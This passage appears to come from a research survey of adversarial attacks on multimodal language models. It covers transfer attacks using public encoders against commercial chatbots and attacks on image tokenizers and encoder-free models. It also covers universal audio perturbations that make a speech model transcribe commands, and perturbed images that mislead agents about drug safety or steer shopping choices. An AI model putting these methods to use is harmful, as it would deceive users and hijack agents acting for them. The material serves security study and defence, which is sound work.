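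Mei and colleagues tracked how far each patch token moved over 100 attack steps. Perturbations computed on FARE moved standard CLIP's tokens far and early in the attack, while those computed on CLIP barely moved FARE's. This fits the explanation, but FARE began as a copy of CLIP, and the encoders in MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL have not been measured this way. For those models, the caption scores are the only evidence. Perturbations computed on a single robust encoder also don't work well against every model, since Qwen-VL keeps nearly three quarters of its score.

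### Ensembles against commercial models

The attacker can also rule out patterns that fool only one network by attacking several at once. They average the loss over an ensemble of public encoders and randomly crop, resize or otherwise vary the image between steps. A pattern that works on only one encoder, or only at one exact position, then has little effect on the average loss.

With a single CLIP encoder, the grounding-driven attack of Zhang and colleagues ruined the caption for 16.6 percent of images on GPT-4o and 12.4 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. With three CLIP encoders and varied inputs, the rates rose to 80.0 and 66.8 percent, and the same combination reached 81.7 percent on the newer GPT-5.4. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 with a single encoder brought the rates on GPT-4o and Gemini to at most about 20 percent. Making the perturbation work across several encoders and varied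 inputs therefore helped far more than making it larger.

Targeted attacks have also improved quickly. M-Attack, published in 2025, matches random crops of the image to a chosen target picture on three CLIP encoders. In September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues) introduced O-Attack, which uses the same three encoders. The researchers altered each of 1,000 photographs towards a random COCO picture, at a budget of 16/255, and submitted them to commercial models. A language model scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the victim's description of the altered photograph matched its description of the target picture, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. M-Attack-V2, an improved version of M-Attack, uses a fourth encoder. The table shows success rates in percent.

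| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Average of all ten commercial models | 36.2 | 65.5 | 77.1 |

On fourteen other models, O-Attack had an average success rate of 81.7 percent. Its success rate was below 50 percent only on ByteDance's Seed 2.0, where it reached 49.2 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for M-Attack.

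O-Attack makes three main changes. It matches features from several late layers of each encoder, where M-Attack uses only the last. It also randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the optimization, so the perturbation cannot depend on any one of them. And it favours perturbations that score evenly across encoders and crops over those with very uneven scores. On six of the commercial models, the full method averaged 81.4 percent. Without the random switching, the average fell to 71.2 percent, and it fell to 60.7 percent when the image features were also limited to the last layer.

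The number of encoders matters less than this might suggest. With a single CLIP encoder, O-Attack still averaged 60.0 percent on those six models, compared with 39.7 percent for M-Attack with three. A fourth encoder added less than a percentage point.

The altered images also made models answer questions wrongly. On VQAv2, average accuracy across six commercial models fell from 60.7 to 16.1 percent. VEAttack had left LLaVA at about 38 percent on the same kind of questions, even though the attacker knew the encoder. O-Attack probably lowers accuracy more because it gives the model a clear view of a different scene, rather than only removing information. If a boat now looks like sheep to the model, it is less likely to guess the answer from the question. More reasoning did not reliably protect models either. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64 percent without reasoning to 70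 percent with high effort.

O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. A faster version takes under a minute and a half and averages 71.7 percent. Computing even one full-model gradient for Kimi K2.5 would require a large server, but the attacker here never loads the model.

O-Attack may not be the strongest method available. Nie and colleagues describe FRA-Attack, a May 2026 method that constrains features and gradients by frequency, but did not include it in their comparison. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) presents VISTA but does not compare it with O-Attack. VISTA covers parts of an image with grey patches, asks an open model to describe what remains, and concentrates the perturbation where covering the image changes the description most. It uses eight surrogate encoders and a perturbation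 budget of 16/255.

Without querying the victim, VISTA succeeded on 93 percent of 100 images for GPT-5, 81 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second version asks the victim itself the questions about covered images, which takes 121 queries per image and raises the success rate by four to six percentage points. On GPT-5 and Gemini, neither version is clearly better than M-Attack, which reached 96 and 81 percent in the same tests. VISTA does better on Claude, where M-Attack succeeded on 9 percent of images.

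### Why the reported rates disagree

The results for GPT models show how much the test conditions matter. All of these attacks ran without queries to the victim.

| Attack and who ran it | Victim | Goal | Encoders | Budget | Criterion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding-driven, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Untargeted | 1 | 8/255 on average | Caption does not fit | 16.6% |
| Grounding-driven, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Untargeted | 3 | 8/255 on average | Caption does not fit | 81.7% |
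| O-Attack, Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Targeted | 3 | 8/255 | Score above 0.5 | 52.0% |
| O-Attack, Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Targeted | 3 | 16/255 | Score above 0.5 | 77.2% |
| M-Attack, Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Targeted | 3 | 16/255 | Score above 0.5 | 29.1% |
| VISTA, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5 | Targeted | 8 | 16/255 | Score of at least 0.3 | 93.0% |

The perturbation budget explains some of the differences between targeted attacks. O-Attack's average success rate across six commercial models falls from 81.4 percent at 16/255 to 47.7 percent at 8/255. The same reduction lowers the success rate of the version of VISTA that queries the victim from 70 percent to at most 5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 4/255, the budget at which VEAttack ruins LLaVA's captions, that version of VISTA reaches 26 percent on GPT-5, 11 percent on Gemini and 1 percent on Claude. An attacker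 who doesn't know the encoder and wants the model to produce a chosen description still needs a perturbation that a careful viewer might notice.

VEAttack failed on Qwen-VL and O-Attack succeeded on commercial models with the same budget of 16/255, so budget does not explain the gap. VEAttack optimized against one fixed encoder and had no target. O-Attack optimized its perturbation to work across crops and randomly altered encoders, and it moved the image towards a real picture that any good encoder should recognize. The jump that Zhang and colleagues saw on GPT-4o suggests that the varied conditions matter more than the target, since their attack had no target picture either.

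The success threshold matters almost as much as the budget. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised theirs from 0.3 to 0.5, the success rate of the query-assisted version on GPT-5 fell from 97 to 69 percent, and at 0.7 it was 45 percent. The 0.3 threshold may still be reasonable. Three people judged 300 of VISTA's results without seeing the scores, and their majority verdict put the success rate at 77.7 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the automatic judge at 0.3. By that standard, the 0.5 threshold that Nie and colleagues chose may understate how often O-Attack succeeds.

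A successful attack can still leave traces of the original image in the model's description. In one of O-Attack's examples, the original shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. For another image, Gemini described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. Someone reading such a description might well suspect tampering, but software that only checks whether it mentions sheep would miss it.

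Success rates for untargeted attacks need to be compared with error rates on unaltered images, and the results in the paper by Zhang and colleagues show why. They say that for question answering they count only correct answers that the attack makes wrong, but this does not match their table, which lists a "success rate" of 51.2 percent for LLaVA on clean images. The attack raises it to 64.2 percent, so most of the apparent success is LLaVA's ordinary error rate. On GPT-4o the rise is larger, from 19.4 to 43.0 percent. They also report that GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 percent of 100 altered chest X-rays, but not how many it gets wrong without an attack, so some of those errors may be ordinary ones.

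The paper doesn't report how often captions of clean images fail. A judge model is given the original image and answers yes or no to whether the caption could describe it, and GPT-5.4 should rarely fail that test on a clean photograph. The weakest of the four attacks tried on GPT-5.4 scored 53.3 percent, so the failure rate on clean images is unlikely to be higher. Four different judge models agreed on about 90 percent of captions, so the choice of judge is a smaller concern than the missing clean rate.

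Nie and colleagues measured a 42.8 percent success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9 percent. The second team used a more lenient threshold, which can only raise a rate, so the threshold cannot account for its lower result. Chance cannot either, because the 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from about 5 to 16 percent. Neither paper explains the difference. The two teams may have prepared the images differently, chosen different surrogates for M-Attack or reached different versions of Claude.

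In the other team's tests, O-Attack succeeded more often on Claude than on GPT-5.4, which also weakens Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's claim that Claude is inherently more robust. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers. Both papers leave little doubt that targeted attacks with public encoders can succeed on most images against several commercial models.

### Why separately trained encoders react alike

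Nie and colleagues looked for common structure in the encoders themselves. They ran 1,000 COCO images through two of their CLIP surrogates and through the encoders of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5. They then compared the last five layers of each with a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. If X and Y hold two encoders' features, with one row per image and the average row subtracted, then:

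CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is high when two encoders represent the same pairs of images as similar, even if their features differ in values or number of dimensions. A score of 1 means the two sets of features are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

Several pairs of late layers were more alike than the two final layers. CLIP's late image layers also aligned with its late text layers, not just at the final one. Most earlier attacks matched only the final layer, so O-Attack uses more layers.

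A rotation is harmless here, although it ruined transfer in the simple model by Gupta and colleagues. Their attacker added a perturbation directly to the features. An attacker who changes pixels lets each encoder compute its own features. If the victim's features are always a rotated copy of the surrogate's, f_V(x) = Q f_S(x), then:

‖f_V(image + δ) − f_V(target)‖ = ‖f_S(image + δ) − f_S(target)‖

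An altered image that matches the target picture on the surrogate then matches it equally well on the victim, whatever Q is.

Real encoders match only approximately, and Nie and colleagues measured how closely they match on ordinary photographs. Two encoders can group photographs in the same way and still respond differently to a faint pattern that no photograph contains. This is probably why standard CLIP perturbations fail on Qwen-VL. Nie and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a high CKA does not show that an attack will transfer.

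What they can prove is a conditional bound. Each combination of encoder, crop and random switching gives the altered image a score for how well it matches the target. If the victim behaves like some reweighted mixture of these combinations, its expected score satisfies:

victim's score ≥ average score − √κ × spread of the scores

Here κ measures how far the victim's mixture differs from the attacker's, and the spread is the standard deviation. The bound shows why O-Attack penalizes uneven scores. A smaller spread limits how much the attack can weaken when the victim differs from the surrogates. But nobody outside the company can measure κ for a closed model, and the victim may not resemble any such mixture.

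Training on captions could plausibly explain the common structure. It pushes an encoder to place pictures close together when people would describe them in similar words, and people describe pictures in much the same way in any dataset. The LLaVA results fit this idea, since SigLIP, which learned from captions, was a better surrogate than DINOv2, which did not. O-Attack also uses captions of the original and target pictures to guide the perturbation, and its average fell from 81.4 to 64.2 percent without them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because SigLIP and DINOv2 differ in other ways and the O-Attack result concerns the attack's loss.

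If the common structure comes from captions, it should cover what people mention when they describe a picture, such as sheep, boats and city streets. There is no obvious reason for it to include a direction that makes a model obey harmful requests, which may partly explain why the images Schaeffer and colleagues optimized for that purpose rarely worked on other models.

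## Image tokenizers, models without an encoder, and audio

An encoder-only attack on LLaVA takes little computation and little access because of four properties of CLIP. CLIP is small compared with the language model, its weights are public, and it is differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. It is also the language model's only source of information about the image. Many designs lack at least one of these properties.

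### Rounding an image to symbols

A discrete image tokenizer turns an image into a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, called a codebook. The language model handles these symbols like pieces of words and can also write them, so the same model can produce images. The tokenizer begins with an ordinary encoder, which computes a vector h for each position in the sequence. It then replaces h with the nearest of the codebook's vectors e₁, e₂ and so on:

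symbol = the k for which ‖h − eₖ‖ is smallest

This rounding blocks the gradient. Suppose each vector had only one number and the codebook contained 0, 1 and 2. If the attacker changes the pixels so that h rises from 0.8 to 0.9, it still rounds to 1, and nothing after the tokenizer changes. The slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined where the result jumps, such as from 1 to 2 at 1.5. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps between the loss and the pixels, so a zero slope at this step makes the whole gradient zero.

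A straight-through estimator gets around this. The forward pass rounds as usual, but the backward pass treats the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1. If a larger code would raise the loss, the attacker can then use the gradient to increase h until it passes 1.5. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small smooth network to replace the rounding. This restored the gradients, but their attacks succeeded less often once the real tokenizer was back in place.

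An attack on the tokenizer alone needs neither method, because the attacker can put the loss on h, before the rounding, and so does not need the codebook. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) did this by increasing the squared distance between the clean and altered vectors, summed over all positions. They also ran end-to-end attacks, which use the correct answers and send gradients through the rest of the system with a straight-through estimator.

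On three image classifiers built on different tokenizers, the tokenizer-only attack usually came close to the end-to-end attack when both ran for 100 steps, falling behind mainly at small budgets. An end-to-end attack at 2/255 cut the accuracy of a classifier based on the UniTok tokenizer from 84.1 percent to zero, averaged over three datasets, even though rounding often cancels a small shift in h.

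An attack can easily change most of the symbols and still fail. On models that use the TiTok tokenizer, failed attacks changed about 125 of the 128 symbols. Presumably many of the new symbols stand for much the same content as the old ones.

Researchers can also see what an attack on a tokenizer has done, because the tokenizer's decoder turns symbols back into a picture. After a targeted attack on UniTok alone, the decoded picture shifts towards the target and the classifier mislabels it, whereas after a targeted end-to-end attack it still resembles the original and the classifier labels it correctly. This fits the earlier evidence that attacks on the front of a model change the apparent scene, while full-model attacks can also exploit details of the later layers.

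Bhagwatkar's team attacked a multimodal model that combines UniTok with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They changed an image of a train by at most 4/255 per pixel so that its vectors matched those of a target picture, and the model described the train as a panda in a zoo. Using gradients through the language model, they made it caption a photograph of a tennis player "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." These are selected examples, so they show that both attacks are possible but not how often they work.

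### Robust tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then trained the tokenizers to resist the attack, using images but no labels. For each training image, they computed an adversarial version with ten attack steps and adjusted the tokenizer's encoder so that its vectors for that version stayed close to the original tokenizer's vectors for the clean image. They left the codebook and the language model unchanged, so the new encoder could directly replace the old one.

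The table shows the multimodal model's accuracy, averaged over three sets of questions about images, under an end-to-end attack.

| Tokenizer | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Trained at 4/255 | 62.5 | 45.2 | 35.2 |
| Trained at 8/255 | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |
| Trained at 12/255 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| Trained at 16/255 | 54.6 | 45.6 | 38.6 |

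Training at 4/255 lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.4 points and raises it under the weaker attack by 35 points. The gains shrink as the training budget grows, and 16/255 is worse than 12/255 in every column. The results cover attacks of up to 4/255, a quarter of the budget that O-Attack used against commercial models.

Like the attacker, the defender saves computation by working only through the tokenizer's encoder. On a small model, a training step through the encoder took 1.17 seconds per image, against 2.56 seconds through the whole model. The robustness of a tokenizer trained on its own also carries over to other tasks. Training a tokenizer and a classifier together on one dataset gave higher accuracy under attack on that dataset, at 79.4 percent against 64.4 percent for the tokenizer trained on its own. But putting the jointly trained tokenizer into another model reduced that model's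 clean accuracy on an image-retrieval task from 71.8 to 15.2 percent, while the tokenizer trained on its own reduced it only to 60.4 percent.

A tokenizer therefore shares most of the properties that make an encoder a convenient target. It is small, its encoder is differentiable up to the last step, and the language model relies on its symbols.

### Models that take patches directly

Fuyu, which Adept released in 2023, has no vision encoder. It cuts the image into patches, multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a matrix and passes the results directly to the language model.

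Gemma 4 12B, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google, has no vision encoder. Researchers also cite the Gemma 4 family as an example of models without an encoder, but its other four models have one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists vision encoders of 150 million parameters for the two smallest models and 550 million for the two largest. Gemma 4 12B instead takes patches of 48 × 48 pixels, multiplies each by one large matrix, adds position information and normalizes the result. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* and the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describe the 12B model the same way.

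A patch of that size holds 6,912 numbers, and the language model takes vectors of 3,840 numbers, so the matrix has about 26.5 million entries. The technical report gives a total of 35 million parameters, which probably includes those that encode position.

This matrix nominally has all four properties, since it is tiny, differentiable and public, and the language model gets the image only through it. But it contributes almost nothing to interpreting the image. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal vectors, which of 31 concepts an image showed. In Gemma, their accuracy was 8.4 percent just after the matrix and 95.5 percent after layer 21 of the language model. In Fuyu, it rose from 9.7 to 91.3 percent. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, it was already 94.2 percent before the language model's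 first layer.

To match a target picture at the matrix's output, an attacker would have to nearly match its pixels, which a faint perturbation cannot do. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and Jiang, 2026) shows how much of the original image remains in the vectors that enter the language model. Images reconstructed from these vectors were clear enough to read five-character codes on 42 of 48 pages for Gemma 4 and 46 of 48 for Fuyu. The same method recovered none of the codes from three models with encoders. Leaving out the encoder may make attacks harder, but it also lets anyone who can read the model's cached vectors read the user's documents.

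### Stopping the gradient at an early layer

An attacker targeting Gemma 4 12B has to pass gradients through some of the language model's own layers, though perhaps not all 48. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the first 12 layers behave much like an encoder. They gave the model the same images with a matching caption, a mismatched one or none. Up to layer 12, the image vectors were nearly the same in every case.

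They also ran each question's text, image and audio through the early layers separately before combining them. Accuracy stayed near its usual 40.4 percent if they combined them by layer 12, but fell towards 25 percent, the rate for random guessing, if they did so later.

An attacker could therefore compute the loss on the image vectors after layer 12. The first 12 layers have 2.73 billion parameters, so each step would take about a quarter of the computation needed for the whole model. With 280 image tokens, a step would take about 3 trillion operations, more than four times as many as a step through LLaVA's encoder. The weights would take up 5.5 GB instead of 24 GB. Because the image vectors at this depth hardly depend on the text, one perturbation should work for many questions.

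Layer 12 may not be the best place to stop. When Harwath's team tested the early layers as a vision encoder on ten tasks, the best layer, layer 10, scored 58.4 on average, while a small SigLIP 2 encoder scored 73.6. The loss can also be applied too late. Ogata and Nakashima added strong random noise to the image vectors at one layer at a time. With noise at any layer up to 22, the model did no better than if it had always given the more common answer. From layer 24 on, the noise had almost no effect, because the model had already moved the information it needed to other positions. A loss on the image vectors should therefore be placed between layers 12 and 22. Even at layer 22, the attacker would save more than half the computation.

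Nobody appears to have tested such an attack. The closest is *LAMP* (2026), which pushes the language model's internal vectors away from their clean values at every layer, so its gradients have to pass through every layer. The spike attack by Ngnawé and colleagues computed gradients from an intermediate layer, so there is no technical obstacle. Ogata and Nakashima's noise was far stronger than anything a faint pixel change is known to cause. A direct test would compute perturbations for the same images with the loss at layer 12, layer 22 and the answer, and compare the damage.

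Even if stopping early works, the attacker loses CLIP's most valuable property, which is that many products share it. Google trained Gemma 4 12B from scratch, so its early layers are useful against that model and versions built from it. If a model of the same design is closed, an outsider can't download any part of it.

The memory saving can also disappear. Inkling-Small, an encoder-free mixture-of-experts model from Thinking Machines, has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. If its parameters are spread evenly over its 42 layers, the first 12 layers take up nearly 160 GB at two bytes per parameter.

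### Encoders that developers train themselves

Many developers keep a separate encoder but do not use a public one unmodified. *AdaLoop* (2026) compares three models: LLaVA has a CLIP encoder, PaliGemma 2 has SigLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder. Having its own encoder does not protect an open model. Zini and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL's encoder directly, because Alibaba had published it with the rest of the weights. If the model were closed, an attacker would not have an exact copy of the encoder.

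Fine-tuned encoders fall in between. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025), for example, adapts SigLIP to images of different sizes. If the model's weights had been secret, an attacker would have had only the original SigLIP to work with.

Further training can change an encoder a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) broke CLIP's features down into a dictionary of concepts and found that about 80 percent of the concepts disappeared after standard fine-tuning. In *ALPS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP and SigLIP 2 extra training meant to make them better at locating objects, and the models' scores on image-text matching tasks fell by 4 to 12 points. Neither experiment trained the encoder together with a language model, so the drift in a real product could be quite different.

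In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained encoders with a language model, using all 31 combinations of five public encoders. They measured how many independent directions each encoder's features effectively used. When they paired ConvNeXt with each of the other four, only CLIP's features spread over substantially more directions than when CLIP was the only encoder. If two products start from the same CLIP weights, those weights may therefore change differently during training, depending on what else is in each model.

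Drift on ordinary photographs also doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will still work. The method for training robust tokenizers is based on FARE's, which keeps a robust encoder's features close to those of the original CLIP, but perturbations computed on standard CLIP barely affected LLaVA with FARE. However, *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) found that attacks transferred well among models with CLIP-based robust encoders and poorly to models with other kinds of encoder, although all the models shared a language model. Someone attacking a fine-tuned encoder can expect the public original to be a better surrogate than an unrelated encoder, but cannot tell in advance how much better.

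### Audio

Most speech models have the same layout as LLaVA, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder. Developers often take the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's public speech recognizer. Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper-large-v3, and Qwen2.5-Omni uses a modified version, according to *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026). Others build their own, as Microsoft did for Phi-4 Multimodal.

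Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio without using its language model. They wanted a single perturbation δ that would work on any recording. They first had a speech synthesizer say the target command and stored the encoder's output, which is one vector per short stretch of sound. Then they adjusted δ over 30,000 steps on a collection of read speech to minimize:

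average over all stretches of 1 − cos( f(recording + δ), f(target recording) )

Here f is the audio encoder, and δ could change the waveform by at most 0.02 at any point. They tested the result on 1,000 recordings from each of three other datasets. An attack succeeded if the model's transcript matched the target command exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted common misspellings of the name. The table gives success rates in percent.

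| Test recordings | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | "Hey Qwen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style speech | 97.7 | 92.0 | 78.1 |
| Difficult read speech | 94.5 | 89.0 | 79.4 |
| One-second words | 85.5 | 93.6 | 61.0 |
| Average | 92.6 | 91.5 | 72.8 |

Random noise of the same size never produced a target command.

These rates are far above the 2 to 47 percent that Zini and colleagues reached with targeted attacks on images, even though one audio perturbation had to work for every recording. The tasks and budgets differ, so the comparison is loose, but audio does give the attacker an advantage. Anyone can record the word "eject", whereas no photograph naturally leads a driving model to answer with it. An attacker with only the audio encoder can therefore choose the exact words that the model receives.

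The measurements by Ziv and colleagues do not support their conclusion that encoder access is enough to hijack the system despite the language model's safety training. A transcript that reads "Unlock the door" shows that the model misheard the recording, but not that an assistant would carry out the command. The researchers also attacked only one model and did not test whether the same perturbation works on other products with a Whisper encoder.

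The savings in time and memory were similar to those for images. Over 1,000 steps on the same graphics card, the encoder-only attack took 2 minutes and 2 seconds and used 7.8 GB of memory, while the full-model attack took 7 minutes and 28 seconds and used 15.5 GB. At that speed, the full 30,000 steps of the encoder-only attack take about an hour. The attacker runs the attack once per command and can then add the perturbation to any number of recordings.

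Gemma 4 12B has no audio encoder either. The model cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and maps each one into the language model with a single matrix, according to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026). An audio attack might be able to stop at an even earlier layer than an image attack, since Ogata and Nakashima's classifiers recognized sounds best at layer 6.

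Harwath and colleagues also trained much smaller networks to imitate the first 12 layers on audio. A version with 200 million parameters, about 7 percent of the original's size, kept most of its performance on standard speech tasks. An attacker could use such a copy as a surrogate encoder after training it on about 8,000 hours of audio. It also seems that nobody has tested whether perturbations computed on the copy would fool Gemma.

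## What this changes for deployed systems

Whether a product is at risk depends on who attacks it. Security engineers describe the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources in a threat model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens. It does not treat resources as a separate item, but they matter for multimodal models because one attack may run on a laptop while another needs a server with more than a terabyte of graphics memory.

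NIST classifies sending an altered image to a finished model as an evasion attack. The attacker usually aims for an integrity violation, in which the system keeps running but produces what the attacker wants. The attacker needs control over an input. NIST treats query access, the ability to send inputs and read the replies, as a separate capability. An encoder-only attack does not need query access, but an attacker who has it can check that an image works before using it.

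### Four attackers

| The attacker has | Must know | Hardware | Can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The whole model | One card for most open models, a multi-card server for the largest | Almost any output, including exact sentences, at budgets as low as 1/255 |
| The exact encoder | Which public encoder the product contains, and that the developer left it unchanged | A laptop or one consumer card | Wrong captions for nearly every image at 4/255, a chosen scene for some images, chosen words rarely |
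| A guess at the encoder's family | Roughly which public encoder the developer started from | A laptop or one consumer card | With one surrogate, anything from almost no effect to wrong answers on about half of images |
| Public surrogates only | Nothing about the victim | One consumer card for a few minutes per image | A chosen scene for most images on several commercial models, usually at 16/255 |

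In the table, an attacker who knows nothing about the model does better than one who can guess the encoder's family. This is only because most results for guessed encoders come from a single surrogate, while those for commercial models come from ensembles with a large budget. Anyone who can guess the family can also run the ensemble attack and add the guessed encoder to it. An attacker who knows less mainly has to accept a more visible perturbation and less control over the output.

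### What secrecy protects

Keeping the language model's weights secret makes it much harder for outsiders to force the model to output exact words or to override its safety training. But it does not stop them from making the model misread images if the image encoder is public and unchanged.

VEAttack's results on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo suggest that replacing the language model does not remove this weakness. A developer who upgrades the language model but keeps the encoder should expect many old adversarial images to keep working.

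Mei and colleagues apply this argument to LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL in their PA-Attack paper, which describes the three as sharing one vision backbone with different language models. But Yi-VL started from a larger CLIP model than LLaVA did, and DeepSeek-VL uses SigLIP. Someone who attacks Yi-VL with LLaVA's encoder has an encoder from the right family, but not the exact one.

Keeping the encoder secret helps, since it forces attackers to use larger perturbations. But a company may find it hard to hide its product's use of a public encoder. An attacker with query access could compute a faint perturbation on each of a dozen public encoders, submit the images and see which image ruins the caption. An exact match should stand out, because a perturbation of 4/255 computed on one standard encoder usually has little effect on another.

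### Which models share an encoder

Developers of open models reuse encoders widely. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use CLIP; PaliGemma 2 and VideoLLaMA 3 use versions of SigLIP; the model in *GroundAnything* shares Kimi K3's encoder; and Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper.

Developers also reuse an encoder across different sizes of the same model. Zini and colleagues point out that all sizes of Qwen2.5-VL share one encoder, which makes up only 0.9 percent of the 72-billion-parameter version.

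Zini and colleagues also argue that images computed on an open model will work against any system with the same encoder. This should hold for misreadings if the other system has identical encoder weights and prepares images in the same way. The attacker then needs to compute each image only once to use it against every such product. A developer who replaces the encoder in one product protects only that product.

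Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this applies to the large commercial chatbots, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the encoders of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks developed on public surrogate models work on these models, but that does not show that they contain a public encoder, since separately trained encoders can respond to an attack in similar ways. The claim that one encoder exposes many products is therefore well supported for open models and products built on them, but speculative for the rest.

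### Who supplies the image

A user who uploads a perturbed image is trying to fool the product itself. This attacker also writes the prompt, reads the reply and can try again. Nie and colleagues report that perturbed images have passed content moderation in tests.

A third party instead puts the image somewhere another person's AI agent will find it, such as a product listing, web page or social media post. The victim is the agent's user, who has done nothing unusual. The third party cannot choose the prompt and may never see the reply. Encoder-only attacks suit this situation because the perturbation does not depend on the prompt.

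A third party who doesn't control the prompt is still limited in what they can do. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit with an imaginary attacker who can make a model perceive any picture while people see the original. Even this attacker can only get answers that the model would honestly give about some picture.

Suppose the visible image is a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died. If a user asks a chatbot with access to current news who died today, no substitute picture will make it name someone who is alive. But an attacker who writes the prompt can ask "who is it?" and make the model perceive a photograph of a particular billionaire. The model correctly names the person, and readers who see the headline next to the reply conclude that this person is dead.

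A third party therefore needs an image that people will ask a harmful question about on their own. In one example from the same paper, the researchers took a photograph of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects and altered it to match a prenatal supplement. They then asked six commercial and open models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Five said yes in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the drug. The attack used public CLIP encoders. Its budget was 32/255, four times the paper's usual one, because the models could otherwise read the text on the package.

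### Altered product images

Online shops invite third parties to upload images, and some people now let agents shop for them. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) built a mock clothing shop that shows five products at a time in a grid. The attacker is a seller who can change one product's photograph by up to 8/255 but does not know where in the grid the product will appear or which products will be beside it.

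This makes the usual targeted attack awkward. An agent selects a product by clicking on coordinates, and the right coordinates change with the product's position. Seip and Hein therefore attacked the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word of its output draws on each part of the screen. Their loss is based on this ratio:

attention to the attacker's product / attention to the whole screenshot

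The attack raises the logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the output words and attention heads that use the image most. It also averages over all five positions and regularly swaps in different competing products. Each image takes about 13,000 gradients through the language model, because the attack runs 500 preparatory steps at one position and 2,500 main steps at all five. Seip and Hein ran it on 40 GB NVIDIA A100 cards. To stay within that memory, they processed the agent's earlier browsing history once and reused the result at every step.

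The test covered 40 altered product images, each shown in 25 grids, on four open models with five system prompts. Without an attack, the agents chose the seller's product 20.7 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With the altered image, the rate rose to 83.7 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for a conventional attack on the model's output.

The attacker needs the weights of a whole model, but not always the exact model that the agent uses. Seip and Hein tested the altered images on four fine-tuned versions of the attacked models. On three of these, the success rate stayed within three percentage points of the original. On Cosmos-Reason2, NVIDIA's version of Qwen3-VL, it fell by 37 to 46 points but remained above chance. A company that builds a shopping agent by fine-tuning an open model therefore gives attackers something close to full access, even if it keeps its own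 weights secret. The images had almost no effect on two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano.

The shop was in one respect an easy setting for the attack, because Seip and Hein left out prices to make every product an equally valid choice. This gave the agents little reason to prefer a competitor. They also tested a mock accommodation site with eight listings that showed prices, ratings and room types. The attack raised the average selection rate on that site from 11.2 to 50.5 percent. The rate reached 89 percent on Qwen3-VL but only 26 percent on GLM-4.6V.

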